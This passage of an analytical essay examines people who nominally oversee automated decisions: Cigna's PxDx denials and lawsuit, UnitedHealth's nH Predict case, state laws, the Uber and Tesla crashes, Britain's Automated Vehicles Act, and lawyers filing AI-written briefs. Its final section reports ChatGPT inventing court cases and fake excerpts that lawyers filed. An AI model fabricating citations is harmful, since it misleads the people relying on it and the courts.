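In a July press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On a fact page about the system, Cigna wrote that it automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims that went through PxDx, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. Cigna said most patients would pay nothing extra after a denial, because providers in its network should not bill them for the difference. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from receiving care.

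If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 per cent, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months, and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay. Fast payment helps doctors who are waiting for their money, but the automatic approvals need no doctor's signature, so their speed does not justify signing the denials quickly. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted that faster payment was the purpose of PxDx, since the company had been paying these claims anyway.

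Cigna and ProPublica differ more on how doctors reviewed the claims than on how many they received at once. Cigna said that a physician reviewed each mismatched claim individually and received no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. The former doctor quoted by ProPublica also mentioned 50. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 would take one minute.

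Cigna has repeatedly objected to the word "algorithm". In its answer to the lawsuit described below, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. PxDx compares codes with a list, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although it involves no machine learning. The lack of machine learning matters little here, because a doctor can approve a simple program's output as thoughtlessly as a complex one's.

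Cigna has a better argument that there was little to review. Its lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* that a medical director looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. The policies drew on peer-reviewed research. If a policy lists a test as useless for the patient's condition, a doctor may learn nothing more from an hour with the file.

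That works only if the diagnosis code captures the reason for the test. Van Terheyden's doctor had ordered the test to check for a deficiency, and the decision depended on whether it was reasonable to suspect one. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims marked for denial lacked even basic information, such as the patient's race and gender. They called the system unfair to patients.

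The override rate, the share of machine outputs that the human reviewer rejects, would help show whether Cigna's doctors exercised judgment. If they regularly took claims out of the batches and approved them, they were exercising some. A rate near zero could mean either that the list was almost always right or that the doctors weren't reviewing the claims. To find out which, independent doctors would have to re-examine a sample of the denials with the full medical records.

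### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Four months after the article appeared, a group of policyholders sued two Cigna companies in federal court in California. They hope to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in the same way. They have not sued any of the doctors who signed the denials.

Cigna is a natural defendant because it administered benefit plans, and the main federal law on employee benefits, known as ERISA, imposes duties on whoever does that. Cigna also has the money to pay damages. The doctors can be held to account too. In 1997, for example, an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to authorise gallbladder surgery. A medical director can therefore be an accountability placeholder, with a licence at risk, even when the lawyers in a dispute concentrate on the insurer.

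Cigna asked Judge Dale Drozd to dismiss the case. He ruled on three claims in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

| Claim | Result in March 2025 | Named plaintiffs still pursuing it in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna wrongly denied benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed | None |
| Cigna breached its duty to plan members (ERISA) | Allowed to continue | Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch |
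| Cigna broke California's Unfair Competition Law | Allowed to continue | Samantha Dababneh |

The second claim concerns a promise in Cigna's plans that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, by the plaintiffs' own account, its doctors used PxDx to deny the claims. Drozd disagreed, writing that Cigna was in effect reading the promise to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which contradicted the promise's plain wording. He reached this conclusion even while assuming that he had to defer to any reasonable reading Cigna gave its own plans.

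The third claim depends on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna again replied that its doctors made the denials. The judge answered that the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on each request.

At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The judge does not decide the merits, as Courthouse News noted in reporting the ruling. No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim or that they failed to use their judgment.

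Drozd did look at evidence on one preliminary question, which he decided in Cigna's favor. One of Cigna's medical officers swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter with details of the codes and the policy, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letters on file. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Those three, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, therefore lost the right to challenge PxDx. Her claim was for an ultrasound, and Cigna says most ultrasounds do not go through PxDx.

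The claim for unpaid benefits failed because none of the plaintiffs had identified a term in their plan that covered their treatment, and they chose not to amend the claim. They could win the remaining case by proving that no doctor made the decision, even if a careful doctor would have decided the same way, because the case no longer depends on whether Cigna should have paid for any particular test. Among other things, they want an order making Cigna change how it handles claims, and Drozd held that ERISA allows one.

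The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. One plaintiff had just left under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. They were sharing those sessions with the lawyers in Snyder v. Cigna, a similar case in Connecticut. The parties asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request that the case become a class action, with the last reply due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

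### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict tool

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, concerns a different way of making a reviewer a placeholder. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient would need care in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. One of them, Gene Lokken, fractured a leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care that summer, and appeals on his behalf failed. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in Lokken v. UnitedHealth.

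The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They also allege that managers pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

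If the allegations are true, naviHealth's employees had more information than Cigna's doctors did. Some dealt directly with patients and the facilities caring for them, but they would have lacked the authority to act on what they learned.

The legal argument resembles the one against Cigna. Federal Medicare law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but Judge John Tunheim let two claims based on the insurance contract proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the question is whether the company broke that promise by using AI.

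UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. A magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, refused. In March 2026 she also ordered the company to produce many of the documents that the plaintiffs wanted, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). They include material on:

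- whether naviHealth designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions
- how much UnitedHealth expected to save on this type of care when it bought naviHealth
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations, going back to November 2017
- what its internal AI Review Board had made of the tool

The evaluation and disciplinary records could be the most revealing. If naviHealth penalized people for departing from the prediction, their signatures are poor evidence that they agreed with it. Records from before 2019, when UnitedHealth began using the tool, would show whether the pressure began with the software. Elkins did not order the company to release its source code, but the code would provide little evidence on these points.

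She also cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account but does not show whether the prediction, a policy change or something else caused the increase. Elkins left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied almost every allegation and noted that the court had not certified a class. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and aimed to have the case ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because Elkins later moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October and told the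 parties to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### What state laws ask of the doctor

State legislators have responded to these cases with rules for doctors as well as software. The rules differ in how easily a doctor can comply with them while still signing quickly.

| Law | What it requires | Could a fast signer comply? |
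|---|---|---|
| California, Health and Safety Code section 1367.01(e), older than the lawsuits | Only a licensed physician or a "competent" licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary | On a literal reading, yes, though Drozd rejected that reading |
| California, SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Software may not deny care on these grounds. A physician or other qualified professional must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances | Not from the codes alone, but perhaps after a glance at the file |
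| Arizona, HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually, use "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Not by signing in batches, but perhaps by clicking through claims one at a time |
| Texas, SB 815, passed in 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Only if the software's part does not count as making the decision |
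| Nebraska, LB 77, passed in 2025 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial | Probably, by claiming that the doctor's agreement was a second basis |

The older California rule specifies who must make the decision but almost nothing about how, so Cigna could argue that a doctor's click was enough. SB 1120 improves on it considerably by listing what the doctor has to consider. A medical director who saw only a procedure code and a diagnosis code could not honestly claim to have considered the patient's clinical history.

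Arizona's law goes further in one respect by requiring the doctor's own judgment about each case. A doctor who approves 50 denials with one click has not reviewed them individually. But if the insurer has the doctor click once for each denial, an outsider will find it much harder to prove that the doctor did not consider each case. The ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation has a similar weakness, because a doctor who glances at one other document can claim to have relied on that too.

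The Texas wording is potentially the strictest of the five. PxDx selected the claims for denial and supplied the reason, so it arguably made part of each decision even if a doctor then read the whole file. Under that broad reading, the law would also forbid some useful arrangements, such as a program that finds doubtful claims for a doctor to examine properly. Regulators and courts will have to decide when selecting a claim counts as deciding it.

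None of the five laws sets a minimum time for a doctor's review. Leaving it out is defensible, because some denials are simple and a doctor could evade the rule by leaving the file open. A daily limit on the number of denials each doctor may sign would be harder to evade. Even a generous limit of 200 would have held the director who signed 121,000 denials in two months to about 8,000. The insurer would have had to hire more doctors or pay more claims.

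General rules can also apply to doctors who sign denials too quickly to review them properly. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica in 2023 that state law already required medical directors to be objective and flexible when evaluating a case. The regulator wrote that a director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, thought the reported review times at least warranted an investigation.

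Enforcing any of these rules requires finding out what the doctor did. SB 1120 lets regulators inspect the software, and the Texas law lets the state's insurance commissioner audit how insurers use automated systems. An inspector who examined only the PxDx list would learn which claims it rejected, but not whether a doctor had read them. The scorecards would have been far more useful. Colorado has approached this problem through rules of evidence.

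Policyholders can enforce some of these rules themselves. California's Unfair Competition Law lets them sue over a breach of another statute, and they used it to bring section 1367.01(e) into the Cigna case. Cigna objected that ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. Drozd replied that ERISA makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. In his view, the physician requirement fell within that exception because it prevents insurers from selling a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a health professional decides.

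The exception does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Such plans cover most Americans insured through a large employer. Medicare Advantage plans like Lokken's are also largely outside state control. For many patients, the promise that a doctor will decide therefore depends on federal rules and on the wording of their plan, which the insurer or the employer can change.

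## Drivers answerable for cars that drive themselves

The law usually treats a person who supervises a self-driving car as its driver the whole time. Unlike Cigna's doctors, who reportedly had far too many decisions to make, this person may have nothing to decide for hours and then have two or three seconds to prevent a death.

Engineers rate driving systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Uber was developing a car for the higher levels, which do not need constant supervision, but it paid people to watch the road while it tested the software.

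### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

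The software predicted where an object would go by combining a typical goal for that kind of object with the object's movements so far. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier movements. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

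| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
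| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car did not respond to the emergency between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact because Uber had designed it to wait. The company worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator that it was waiting.

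After that second, the car would brake if the permitted level of braking could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Vasquez got this alert when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

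Those simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber solved the radar conflict by changing its own radars' frequency, and kept Volvo's braking on.

### What Vasquez was doing

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from that point she was clearly visible under the streetlights. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Herzberg appears only in the last two seconds of the car's video, but investigators who went to the site at night found they could see much better than the video suggests.

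Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes, and had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

The authorities said the driver was streaming a show on her phone, Fox News reported in *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. Records from the streaming service show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

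Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's data contradicted her. Her lawyers later said instead that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee.

The camera inside the car recorded where she looked, but no phone was in view. Before the drive, it had filmed her putting one at the bottom of the centre console, which supports the prosecution's account. The streaming records alone do not support it, because she could have been listening without watching. She pleaded guilty before a trial could test the two accounts. In both accounts she was looking at a phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. But if she was reading work messages, Uber's way of communicating with operators may have contributed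 to the distraction.

### What Uber had left to her

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The company told investigators that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to test more cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the operator to look up.

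Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Every car had a camera that faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The self-driving division, which employed more than 1,000 people, had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

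The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB added that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Other contributing factors included Arizona's weak oversight of testing, the methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood and her crossing where pedestrians had to give way.

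In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona county prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for charging Uber criminally. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, KTNV reported.

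### Was Vasquez a placeholder?

Vasquez had more control over the outcome than Jeffrey Stephan had over most of what he signed at GMAC. On the night of the crash, she had a clear view of the road and enough time to stop. Her three weeks of training had included practice with dummies that moved into the road, and she could override the software at once by braking or steering. She therefore had the information, time, competence and authority that real oversight requires.

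Her incentive to use them was weaker. She could lose her job for using a phone, but only if someone caught her, and nobody seems to have been checking. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and in the last quarter of 2017 Uber had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Most glances at a phone had no consequences, so the risk of the next one probably seemed negligible.

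It was fair to hold Vasquez partly responsible, because streaming a show for the whole trip goes well beyond the normal decline in attention. But Uber's design depended on operators still watching closely after dozens of uneventful trips, which few people could do. A conscientious operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night, but over thousands of hours of testing, even conscientious operators would sometimes have looked away at the wrong moment. So the job came close to making whoever held it an accountability placeholder, even though Vasquez could have done it much better.

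The aftermath partly fits Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Vasquez was the only person who faced criminal charges, although Uber had disabled one braking system, delayed another and removed the second operator. But she had far more control over the car than this definition implies.

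### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured. Angulo and her family sued Tesla. They also sued McGee separately and settled that case, according to Fortune (2025).

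McGee bore much of the blame. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit. Just over a minute before the crash, a message had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and he testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely and watch for stop signs.

But Tesla had evidence that he was not doing that job. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and then driving on. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout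 and was one warning away from another.

Years earlier, Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", which is close to a definition of an accountability placeholder. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and he said that public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had not influenced his decision to buy the car. He still believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle. The car's sensors detected the Tahoe, a pedestrian and the stop sign, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake.

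Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed two claims but let a jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn drivers properly. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury had cleared Tesla and the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Unlike that driver, the victims in Benavides were not in the Tesla.

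The plaintiffs told the jury that the car should have had three more safety features:

- a location limit to keep Autopilot off roads like the one where McGee crashed
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The location limit may be the easiest to defend. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers use Autosteer on a two-lane country road. A camera might have detected McGee reaching for his phone. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had done at the same junction.

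In August 2025, the jury put 33 per cent of the blame on Tesla (Electrek, 2026) and 67 per cent on McGee. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla had to pay only its own share, plus punitive damages.

| | Share of blame | Share of compensatory damages | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| George McGee | 67% | About $86 million, but he had already settled for an undisclosed sum | None |
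| Tesla | 33% | About $43 million | $200 million |

Tesla's share included $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers, and that it had not shown the disregard for human life that Florida requires for punitive damages (Stempel, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court, and the case was still pending in August 2026.

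Business groups supporting the appeal argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the three features were not standard in 2019 and that nobody had identified a car that would have prevented the crash. They also warn that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason and cause rear-end collisions. They argue that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for leaving out others.

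The warning about braking is reasonable, but the point about industry standards is weaker for the driver-facing camera and the restriction to mapped highways, because General Motors had offered both in its Super Cruise system since 2017. A jury could reasonably conclude that Tesla could have done the same.

The punitive damages may be more vulnerable on appeal. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million award is nearly five times Tesla's share but only about one and a half times the full $129 million, so whether it exceeds the limit may depend on which figure the court uses.

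McGee was less of a placeholder than Vasquez because he chose when to use Autopilot and was pressing the accelerator himself. But Tesla relied on him to supervise its system even after its own records had shown 23 times that he often did not. The jury could account for both facts by dividing the blame between him and Tesla, whereas Arizona's prosecutors could only decide separately whether to charge Uber and whether to charge Vasquez.

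### How Britain plans to move the liability

The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act sets out in advance who is responsible while a car is driving itself, instead of asking a court to divide the blame after a crash.

Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. If the car needs such a person, they get no special protection and remain liable as the driver. The government must set safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

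Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company (usually the manufacturer or software developer) that takes responsibility for how the car drives itself. If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault or suspend the car's authorisation. The company and its managers can also face criminal charges if they withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result.

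While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", someone who could take control but is not driving. They cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, so they would not commit an offence if it sped or hit a pedestrian. They must still hold a licence and be fit to drive, so they cannot be drunk. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance, the car's condition and children's seat belts.

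Some cars will be able to drive themselves only in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. Before a car leaves those conditions, it can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take control within a set period. The car must be able to drive safely during that period and, if the user does not respond, to deal with that safely, for example by stopping. The user's immunity ends when they take control or the period expires, whichever comes first.

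Cars without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, need a licensed operator to oversee each journey.

| Situation | Who answers for bad driving |
|---|---|
| Test car that needs a safety driver, like Uber's | The safety driver |
| Driver assistance, like Autopilot | The driver |
| Authorised self-driving feature is on | The authorised self-driving entity |
| The car has issued a transition demand, but the period has not expired | The authorised self-driving entity |
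| The user has taken control, or the period has expired | The user |

The rules for compensation are different. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must pay the victim first, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that a particular person was careless. By contrast, Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021 and was still defending the verdict five years later.

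In June 2025, the UK government said it aimed to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward its small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services with no safety driver, which it now planned for spring 2026. The full timetable depends on detailed regulations and the safety principles.

### Would the Act have changed either case?

The Act would not have given Vasquez immunity. Uber's car needed a person to watch the road, so she would have been its driver under British law too. Uber could not have removed her liability by applying for authorisation, because software that was not designed for people crossing outside a crosswalk would almost certainly have failed the safety test.

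If a regulator had authorised the car anyway, Vasquez could lawfully have stopped watching the road, and Uber would have had to answer for how the car drove. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not have shifted responsibility back to her, because the Act requires a transition period long enough for the user to prepare and take over. The Act also provides for official inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles without assigning blame, as the NTSB already did in the United States after the Tempe crash.

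McGee would not have had immunity either, since Autopilot requires a driver to pay attention. The Act could have affected Tesla's advertising, because it makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people about whether it can drive itself without monitoring. A commercial claiming that the driver is there only for legal reasons would be an obvious candidate for prosecution. But the Act's immunity rules would not have made Tesla restrict a customer with 23 strikeouts.

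So the Act gives the least protection to people who supervise the least capable systems. This is partly deliberate, because immunity would remove a reason for them to watch a car that still needs watching. The alternative is to put more pressure on the company, for example by requiring it to monitor drivers better or to share the cost when it knows they are not paying attention.

### Taking over within seconds

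A user-in-charge could still become a placeholder just after a transition period ends. Suppose a car on a motorway issues a demand to take over while its user is watching a film, as the system allows. The user takes the wheel, misjudges a lorry's speed and causes a crash. They are legally the driver again but may not yet understand the traffic around them.

The length of the transition period is therefore crucial. The Act does not set a single length for all cars, and the right length will depend on the system. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, a motorway feature, generally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after its demand before beginning an emergency stop. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 310 metres in that time.

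Ten seconds is usually enough to grip the wheel and look up, but it may not be enough to drive well. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their steering. Drivers can still avoid many hazards during that time, but the finding suggests that a person can have full legal responsibility before they have recovered their full ability to drive.

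The user also has an incentive to spend the whole period looking around instead of taking over as soon as they hear the demand, because they lose their immunity the moment they take over. Waiting may be safer on an empty motorway, but not if the user has already seen a hazard that the car has missed. A court would probably consider the circumstances when judging someone who had just taken over, but the user cannot know in advance how lenient it would be.

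Regulators could reduce this risk by testing the handover on ordinary drivers before authorising a car. The drivers should be doing something the system permits, such as watching a film, when the car signals them to take over. Regulators should measure how quickly the drivers touch the wheel and whether they can avoid a hazard at the end of the transition period. If many cannot avoid the hazard, the car needs to give more notice or be able to stop safely without their help.

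## Lawyers who sign filings written with AI

Lawyers have signed hundreds of filings citing court decisions that an AI system invented, even though personal liability should work better here than almost anywhere else. A lawyer usually has hours or days to review a filing, while a driver taking over from a self-driving car may have ten seconds to understand the traffic. The lawyer also has the training to recognise a bad argument and the authority to remove it. Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes, and a lawyer who skips this can face a fine or lose the right to practise.

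### What the signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion. By filing it, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing the law, after an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The judge asks what a reasonable lawyer would have checked before filing, so good intentions are no defence. In 1989, the US Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as personal and "nondelegable", so the signer is still responsible when a colleague did the research. Since 1993, the signer's firm has normally shared the responsibility.

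English lawyers' professional codes similarly forbid them to mislead the court and hold solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. The High Court applied these duties to AI in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, even if someone else did the research. A careless signer risks a costs order and referral to a regulator. A lawyer can be imprisoned for contempt of court, for up to two years, only if they knew that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true.

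### When someone else added the citations

The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading any of the cases it cited. When the judge demanded copies of cases that nobody could find, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

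Two years later, three lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, made a similar mistake while defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a lawsuit by a prisoner. According to *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, William Cranford drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and five were false. Cranford, who did not know that Reeves had used AI, corrected the grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions.

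The other supervisor, William Lunsford, led the practice group, and his name was also in the signature block. He did not read the first motion. He skimmed the second, focusing on the facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes.

Each of the three lawyers either relied on someone else to check the citations or left them unchecked. Cranford did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it, and he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior colleague's work.

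This routine had probably caused little trouble before. Lunsford told the court that he and Reeves took most of the authorities they added from earlier briefs, so those cases at least existed. After the error came to light, Butler Snow hired another firm, whose 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Cranford had the training, the authority and the legal database he needed to check the citations, but he seems not to have expected a check to find anything. He was an accountability placeholder for the citations Reeves added, but not for the rest of the motions, which he wrote himself.

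Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so Judge Anna Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires conduct equivalent to bad faith. She found that all three lawyers' conduct met that standard because even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave the lawyers no credit for it.

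She released two other lawyers whose names were on the motions. Cranford had added one of the names by mistake, and the other lawyer had received drafts by email but had no supervisory role. Lunsford was answerable because he ran the team and let Cranford use his name, not merely because his name was printed on the motions.

### The duties of people in charge

In Ayinde, a homeless man sought temporary housing from a London council. A trainee barrister wrote legal arguments for him that cited five non-existent cases. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the trainee drafted a reply dismissing the citations as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor at Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity, told a paralegal to send the reply after changing "me" and "I" to "we". The charity had no practice of checking barristers' citations.

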